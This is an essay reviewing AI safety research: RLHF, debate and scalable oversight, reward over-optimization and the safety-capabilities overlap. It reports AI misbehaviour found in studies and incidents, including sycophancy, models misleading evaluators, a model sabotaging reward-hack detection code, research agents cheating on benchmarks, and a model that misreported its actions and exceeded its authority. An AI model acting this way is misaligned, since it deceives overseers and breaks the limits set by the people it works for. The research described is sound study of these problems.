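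The researchers had people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6, about the average for summaries written by people, roughly 5% of the time, and a 5 roughly 15% of the time. Most were clearly worse than a person's and often read like lists of events. A model that processes one section at a time can easily leave out a detail in chapter two that becomes important at the end.

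The team next had a model point out faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that labelers who saw a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws. The labelers needed the help, since people in that study missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

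Larger models wrote better critiques, but the faults in their summaries were also harder to find. Models could sometimes recognize a bad answer without being able to say what was wrong with it, and an overseer who relied on critiques would miss such faults. OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reported that reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs, though the model also reported bugs that did not exist.

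Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled the training examples, mistakes included, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that GPT-4 closed:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

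If the weak model scores 60, and the strong model scores 70 with weak labels but would have scored 80 with true ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% once the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over the weak labels. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The method did worst on this task, which RLHF depends on for its reward model.

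### Debate with weaker judges

Early results for debate depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without help. Some of this gain came from debaters quoting the story. Also in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers gave judges the same information as the debaters and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

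*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming tasks and logic puzzles with answers that a computer could check. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often stopped checking its claims.

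Letting the two sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit in these tests. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so the best version of debate here looks much like OpenAI's 2022 critique method.

Debate also helped human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

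Random guessing would get 50%, so judges who had read a debate were still wrong very often. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise they report, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

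All these experiments measured whether debate helps a judge decide. The original proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, did this. One model learned both to solve math problems and to critique the solutions. A weaker model acted as the judge, without seeing the correct answers.

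Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed high. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, when nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

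In early runs, the critic also won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favored long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though it cut short some useful explanations. The researchers could confirm that the fix worked because math problems have known answers, unlike the tasks that debate is meant for.

Formats other than debate may suit some judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having two models work through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but with stronger judges it did slightly worse. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) reports that people without expertise could guide a model toward a better specification for a website by answering a series of simple questions.

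No oversight method yet stays reliable as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) used Elo scores to rate models in four oversight games. When the system was rated 400 points above the overseer, a gap that would give the stronger player in chess about a 91% chance of winning, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% in the other three games. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

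### Whether the next step came

Ngo judges that the next step mostly never came, based on what he saw AI companies do. In *What just happened?*, he writes that he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and that neither went far. In his account, Anthropic let AI systems take over more and more of the judging instead of finding ways for people to check them. He suspects the company can no longer reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

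His verdict is too harsh on the research. The book summaries and the critiques were real attempts to extend human supervision, and debate training now has a positive result with a capable model. The verdict is closer to the truth about what companies do in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

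Companies may be using more of the promised method than they document. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to give its labelers AI critics. Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on this problem, wrote in reply to Ngo that he now publishes less of his work because some of it involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models and some would make competitors' models more valuable. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the method exists inside companies.

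Christiano underestimated the model size that debate would need by a factor of a hundred, which explains part of the delay and reduces the value of having started early. He had expected Curie to be large enough, and outsiders usually put Curie at about 7 billion parameters. If he meant parameters, debate needed around 700 billion, four times as many as GPT-3 had. OpenAI had no model that large in 2020, when his team finished developing RLHF. The head start could therefore help the book and critique experiments but not debate. Products began using RLHF by 2022, and the best evidence that debate training works came four years later.

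### Flattery and persuasion

RLHF produced failures for safety researchers to study. The best known is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It follows naturally from learning what people approve of. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, so a reward model that predicts those choices well will reward flattery.

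RLHF is not the only cause of flattery in language models, since base models also produce it. Casper and colleagues concluded that RLHF had not solved the problem and sometimes made it worse, but that nobody knew how much of it RLHF caused.

OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale on April 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

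According to OpenAI, one reward signal learned from people restrained the flattery and another encouraged it. Researchers had described the mechanism years earlier, so the company had the knowledge to check for it routinely but had not done so.

A more worrying failure is that models can become better at seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions or its computer programs. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but wasn't correct more often, even though nobody had asked it to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Casper and colleagues describe a simpler case in which a robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object but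 instead learned to move between the object and the evaluators, which looked like grasping on a flat image.

### A curve for over-optimization

The 2020 summary experiments had shown that labelers eventually dislike the outputs a reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments for every measurement would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against the smaller models, and recorded the large model's scores for the results.

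When they optimized as WebGPT did, by keeping the best-scoring of many answers, the improvement by the large model's standard followed roughly

improvement = d(a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the average logarithm in the drift penalty. a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain. Improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b.

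If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, keeping the best of about 150 answers makes d equal to 2, and the improvement peaks at 0.8. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3, and the improvement falls to 0.6, even though the small reward model gives these answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. Larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

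This turned the 2016 agenda's warning about learned rewards into something developers can measure and plan for. But the large reward model was a stand-in that researchers could query as often as they liked. Developers ordinarily have no such model, so they may know that the curve turns down without knowing where.

### When reward hacking spreads

Later work suggests that learning to reward hack on one task can change how a model behaves on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals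 and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

This experiment shows a danger of reinforcement learning in general more than of learning from human preferences, because its rewards came from automatic tests. Preference training came afterward, as a remedy. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. More varied prompts worked better. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which seems to have stopped it from connecting cheating with being a bad actor in general.

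### The limits catalogued in 2023

Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems with RLHF. They classed 13 as tractable, meaning that better versions of RLHF could deal with them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a different method. Labelers' carelessness is tractable, for example, while their inability to judge very difficult work is fundamental. Casper and colleagues admit that the line between the two categories is not sharp.

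A fundamental problem is that comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a labeler always values type A answers at 1. The labeler values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and treats them as worth 0. B is worth at least 4 on average, yet the labeler prefers A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives A a score 0.4 points higher, and training favors the worse answer.

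Evidence since 2023 has not removed any of the fundamental problems, though it has eased some of them:

| Fundamental problem | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People judge difficult work badly | Still true without help; critiques and debate help somewhat |
| Models can win approval by misleading people | Still true, with direct experimental evidence |
| Good human feedback is expensive | Eased by AI judges, which make mistakes of their own |
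| Each kind of feedback is either crude or laborious | Still true of comparisons |
| One reward function cannot capture a person's values, or a whole society's (two problems) | Still true of any single reward model |
| Reward models misjudge some outputs, and training exploits their errors (two problems) | Still true; Kenton and colleagues reduced the damage with debate |
| A system can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards | Unresolved |
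| Trained systems may seek power | Unresolved, and the argument is still largely theoretical |

Some of the tractable problems also remain. Casper and colleagues classed flattery of labelers' opinions as tractable, but two years later OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. Developers can often fix a tractable problem and then bring it back by changing the source of feedback.

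### Problems exposed or covered up

On one reading, RLHF did what its defenders promised. It removed cruder faults, which let researchers see sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking in real systems while the systems were still fairly weak. Before 2017 these problems were mostly thought experiments. By 2022 researchers could plot a curve for one of them, and by 2026 they had tested a remedy on a capable model.

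The opposite reading is that RLHF improves a model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying problem in place. The Anthropic experiment directly supports this, because chat training made the model look safe in conversation while it remained unsafe in other work. RLHF can also make a model's errors harder to spot. Casper and colleagues note that it damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right. Before RLHF, someone with access to GPT-4's probabilities could tell fairly well when it was guessing.

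The two readings are compatible because they apply to different people. Researchers who can compare a model before and after training, and test it in settings other than chat, learn a great deal from what RLHF hides. A customer who sees only the polite finished model learns much less, and a manager deciding whether to release it may also learn less. Christiano was right that researchers could still train models without RLHF and study them. The objection is stronger against companies that treat good behavior in chat as evidence of general safety.

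### What could have been learned without a product

Most of these findings did not require customers. The book and critique experiments used paid labelers, and the over-optimization study used a reward model in place of people. The studies of misleading answers and debate training needed capable models, but nobody had to sell those models first. OpenAI could have done much of this work even if it had kept its chatbots private, as Anthropic did with its chatbot in 2022.

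Products did help pay for the capable models, and they attracted more researchers to the problem. Casper and 31 colleagues, most of them at universities, gave RLHF's use in leading commercial models as a reason for their survey. Commercial success had made RLHF widely used by then, but they complained that little public work had tried to set out its flaws systematically, six years after the first experiments on games and robots.

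It also made some knowledge harder to share. Marks's reasons for publishing less would have been weaker at a laboratory with nothing to sell. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a lesson that did depend on a product, because the model's flattery came partly from ChatGPT users' ratings. Even then, OpenAI could probably have found the fault in a trial with paid volunteers if it had tested for flattery.

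## Whether other safety problems show the same pattern

Critics chose preference training as their example after it had succeeded, so it cannot show how often tractable safety work turns into a product. Other problems from the 2016 list, and some that researchers took up later, give a better idea. The relevant questions for each are whether researchers could make progress on it when they chose it and whether their work later improved products.

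| Problem | Tractable when chosen? | Did the work improve products? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Yes | Yes, within about five years |
| Penalties for side effects | Yes, in simulations | Hardly |
| Safe exploration | Yes, in simulations | A little, in industrial control |
| Interpretability | Partly | Somewhat, from about 2025 |
| Scalable oversight | Partly | Probably, as a way to grade training tasks |
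| Automated alignment research | Yes, for faults with good tests | Too early to tell |
| Keeping AI agents within their authority | Partly | Failure here stopped a product launch |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical theory | No | No |

These ratings are rough, and some could change as companies sell more systems that act on their own.

### Side effects and safe exploration

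In 2016 these two problems were about as tractable as learning from human feedback, because researchers could study both in small simulated worlds. In 2018 a DeepMind group tested penalties for changes to such a world that an agent could not undo. The agent would lose reward for breaking a vase, but not for moving a chair that it could move back. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that counted accidents during training separately from reward.

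The penalties had no obvious commercial use. A chatbot that only writes text cannot break household objects, and companies rarely trained household robots by trial and error in customers' homes. Safe exploration had some industrial use. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling of several data centers, and the system discarded actions whose results it could not predict with confidence. The system saved energy but did not lead to an investment boom.

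General progress in AI may also have reduced some safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a better model of the world makes an agent both more capable and less likely to cause unintended harm. An agent that plans further ahead may likewise avoid actions it cannot undo.

These cases count against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that any tractable safety problem is commercially valuable. GPT-3's customers ran into its failure to follow instructions every day, but hardly anyone yet owned a system that could cause serious side effects.

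### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Olah has led much of this work, most recently at Anthropic. In *What just happened?*, Ngo counts the early work by Olah's team there as valuable science, though he is otherwise harsh about the company. For years, interpretability research had little commercial use.

Interpretability research has begun to find commercial uses. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. By late 2025, the Japanese internet company Rakuten was using Goodfire's methods to find personal information in messages to its AI systems. A small program reads the model's internal activity and flags names or addresses, which is cheaper than having another large model read every message.

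Interpretability has also become a tool for training. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude reduced flattery in other models partly through activation steering, which changes a model's internal representations while it writes. Claude steered a model away from flattering answers, then trained the model on the better answers that resulted.

These uses mostly repair or guard existing models, and they appeared roughly a decade after Olah and others began studying the subject. A developer would gain far more from understanding why one network reasons better than another, so the effect on capabilities could still become large.

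### Oversight as a training signal

Scalable oversight is the closest successor to preference training, and it may have the most commercial value. If people or AI judges could reliably grade work that a program cannot check, such as a legal strategy or a research plan, developers could train models on it at scale.

Ngo thinks grading this kind of work could be the next big bottleneck in capabilities. He expects most oversight methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but too weak to supervise much more capable ones. Companies would then get most of the benefit. Google DeepMind's debate training fits the first half of this prediction, since adding a critic also made the model better at math. It cannot test the second half, which is about much more capable models.

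Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint in *Safetywashing*, writing that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for grading a model's intermediate steps and improving its performance in mathematics. But the overlap also has a benefit. A grader that is harder to fool rewards a model more for being right and less for being merely convincing, which helps safety as well as the product.

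### Automated alignment research

AI models now help develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the questions of how alignment could keep up and whether models could help with that too. Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

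In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

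The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. An agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

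According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues found that the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. People worked on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this, and each cost about $4 an hour in Claude usage, compared with $150 an hour for a person. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

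The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

A final test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it was working directly to improve results on the audit used in the comparison, while Anthropic's full training also has to deal with faults outside these ten.

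The obvious objection is that little in this procedure is specific to alignment. If somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with programming tests, the same agents would be doing capabilities research, and Anthropic has published the software that runs them. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the work as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems.

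Ngo argues that making models better at alignment research is very similar to making them better at capabilities research. He can easily imagine that such a program, if it had existed a few years earlier, would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. His objection applies more strongly to improving the agents than to the August experiment, which used a model Anthropic already had. Companies were already using AI agents to develop new models, so the experiment probably taught them little about doing so.

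Some safety researchers do want to improve the agents. They propose to speed up the development of the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, who support a version of this, admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes the idea because weaknesses in these abilities also hold back capabilities research. Its example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but helped lead to reasoning models.

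The post also responds to people who doubt that a few safety researchers could speed up an industry spending billions. Those people often believe that the abilities they want to improve are neglected and easy to improve. If these abilities overlap with what companies need, it is hard to also believe that companies have already found all the easy improvements.

The best defense of automated alignment research is that there may be no good alternative. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work, and that AI-driven progress could leave little time for it. He thinks people should try extremely hard to automate this work, even though the attempt could fail in many ways.

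One reader replied that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Developers can judge it by revenue or chip production, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgments that may be wrong, and a serious failure may be permanent. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. They expect some harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, so each experiment would take much longer and alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* also disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as models become more capable.

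*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that even agents that are not trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing faults with established benchmarks. Their monitor still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

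Choosing measurable faults made the results easier to trust, but it also brought the work closer to ordinary quality control. Customers dislike invented facts, leaked personal information and models that follow instructions hidden in a web page. Companies therefore already have reasons to pay for most of the alignment work that is easiest to automate.

### A launch stopped by alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

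OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming product Codex. It canceled the launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A technique that fixed these faults in time would have been worth at least the income OpenAI lost by waiting. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* concludes that a release can depend as much on controlling a model's behavior as on making it more intelligent.

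Unauthorized action is closely related to the side effects on the 2016 list. An agent that finishes a task by using a tool without permission is like the robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. Few developers used the early penalties for side effects because few products could act on their own. After companies began to sell agents, a related fault stopped a launch.

Fixing a safety problem can also make a model less useful. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing things it had no permission to do. Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. An agent that stopped to ask about every step would be safer but much less useful, like the robot in Amodei's example that asks its owner a question every two minutes. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train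 it further, so a good solution would let the company sell a more independent agent.

This supports the critics' claim that fixing a fault can remove an obstacle to a sale, but OpenAI was under pressure from more than its customers. Its agents had recently broken into outside systems, a Senate hearing was about to begin, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing models without outside safety checks. OpenAI also decided for itself what was acceptable. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

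OpenAI could detect the faults that stopped the launch, and they would have affected its users directly. A model that behaved well in every test but was dangerous in some rare situation would have gone on sale as planned.

### Avoiding capabilities externalities

A third position is that safety researchers should choose work that leaves general capabilities unchanged. People who hold it accept neither the critics' general suspicion of practical safety work nor the defenders' view that a useful by-product is welcome.

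In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "capabilities externalities" for general capability gains that are a side effect of improving a safety measure. They thought such gains had a mixed effect on safety, since a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore argued that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would.

Preference training was one of their examples. They wrote that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences across tasks such as summarizing and programming can amount to making models more intelligent. Because they published this before ChatGPT came out, it is better evidence that the effect was foreseeable than anything critics wrote afterward. They suggested that researchers could instead teach models about lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge. Similarly, a researcher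 interested in truthfulness could work on honesty, or on models' awareness of their own uncertainty, and leave general accuracy to others.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal, then measure its effect on general abilities, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy in recognizing images. Suppose two methods each raise a safety score by ten points, but only one also makes the model better at everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the other method. They show that such methods exist for anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without raising accuracy.

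They also answer the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers. They say that plenty of other people are already doing that, and safety researchers can use the results later. This is close to Christiano's view that researchers could usually wait for larger models.

Chen and colleagues applied only half of this test. They rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but would have accepted one that raised all three. Half an hour of training on one chip is unlikely to produce large gains, but in a bigger project the same rule would not rule out capabilities externalities.

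InstructGPT shows a more serious limitation of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Training made the model more truthful and less likely to invent information, while most of its scores on standard language tests fell. It would have come close to passing Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, yet it led to ChatGPT. Their test is meant to detect new abilities, but InstructGPT mainly made existing abilities easier to use. A researcher who worries that sales will attract investment would also need to measure a method's commercial value. For example, a company that is afraid to release a model because of jailbreaks would pay for a defense that didn't improve the model's test scores.

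### How closely safety scores follow capabilities

Ren and colleagues measured the overlap between safety and capabilities. They first ran 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language on 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, on 27 base models. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread.

They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It gives each benchmark j a weight w_j. If z_ij is model i's rescaled result on that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

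capabilities score of model i = sum over all j of (w_j × z_ij)

If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, each would have a weight of about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. With all 12 benchmarks, this single score captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

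The last step compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in capabilities and 1, 3, 2, 4 in safety. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. If the safety order were exactly reversed, it would be −100%. In the results for chat models, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

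| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62.1% |
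| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

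The capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So several safety benchmarks correlated with general capabilities at least as strongly as capabilities benchmarks did with each other. The two human preference benchmarks were in the same range, which supports critics' claims about preference training.

More capable models did worse at avoiding flattery, and the correlation was almost as strong among base models (−65.6%), so preference training cannot fully explain the trend. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems like this, which larger models will not solve by themselves.

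Ren and colleagues also found that the results were hard to predict by argument. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves, and their correlations have opposite signs. The results can also change as models change. Ren and colleagues think that some older robustness tests measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do. They want developers to recheck the correlations whenever training methods change, which means that their own figures from 2024 would need rechecking too.

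### Correlation and adoption

More capable models tend to score higher on many safety tests, but this correlation does not show that raising a model's score makes it more capable. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they are older, but reading lessons do not make them taller. Computing power may play the role of age here, since models trained with more of it did better on the capabilities tests and on many of the safety tests.

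Calibration provides a clear example. A common measure called the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, even though it is supposed to measure whether a model's confidence is justified. The reason is that the score has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p)

In this simple case, a model always reports the same confidence and is right a fraction p of the time. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has no calibration error and scores 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time also has no calibration error, but it scores 0.24 because it is right less often.

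Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they don't trust people to keep to such comparisons. Once a benchmark becomes popular, a developer can improve its model's score by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. This is a good reason to distrust a company's safety claims, but it doesn't show that the original research made AI more capable.

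Experiments that change one model at a time are better evidence of cause and effect. Chen and colleagues reduced deception, flattery and invented facts in models of fixed size without giving them a stronger model to imitate. So safety scores can rise a good deal for reasons other than greater general ability.

Another objection is that safety work with no effect on capabilities may go unused. Gleave hopes for safety techniques that companies will adopt because they improve the product, and the post on a negative alignment tax expresses the same hope. Hendrycks and Mazeika also care about adoption, but they would pursue it by making safety features cheaper and less harmful to performance.

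The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies will adopt a safety technique that does not raise capabilities if it fixes a fault serious enough to stop a release. But neither capability gains nor blocked releases give companies much reason to fix faults that they cannot detect or that harm only outsiders. Whether they fix those faults probably depends on laws or on the developer's conscience.

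### Keeping results private

Some researchers have gone further and kept their findings to themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in 2018 that it would keep its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that insights into how intelligent systems work would also help people build them. Secrecy can cover findings that the two-step test would miss, because a researcher may not know at first what an idea will be good for.

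Keeping research unpublished also has serious drawbacks. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in the work or build on it, and funders have trouble judging whether it deserves support. In 2020 the institute said that its main research program of those years had largely failed. Other researchers could learn little from the failure because most had never seen the work.

The benefit of secrecy depends on how long it lasts. Written-out reasoning became widely known within a few years, although several people had kept quiet about it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even a vague description may let someone else reproduce a technique. It recommends that researchers decide before they start how they will handle a dangerous finding, and that they invite criticism of their plans, publicly if the idea is safe to discuss.

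Secrecy has a different effect inside an AI company. The institute had no product that could use its unpublished results. When Marks's team at Anthropic withholds a method, competitors may not get it, but Anthropic can still use it to train the models it sells.
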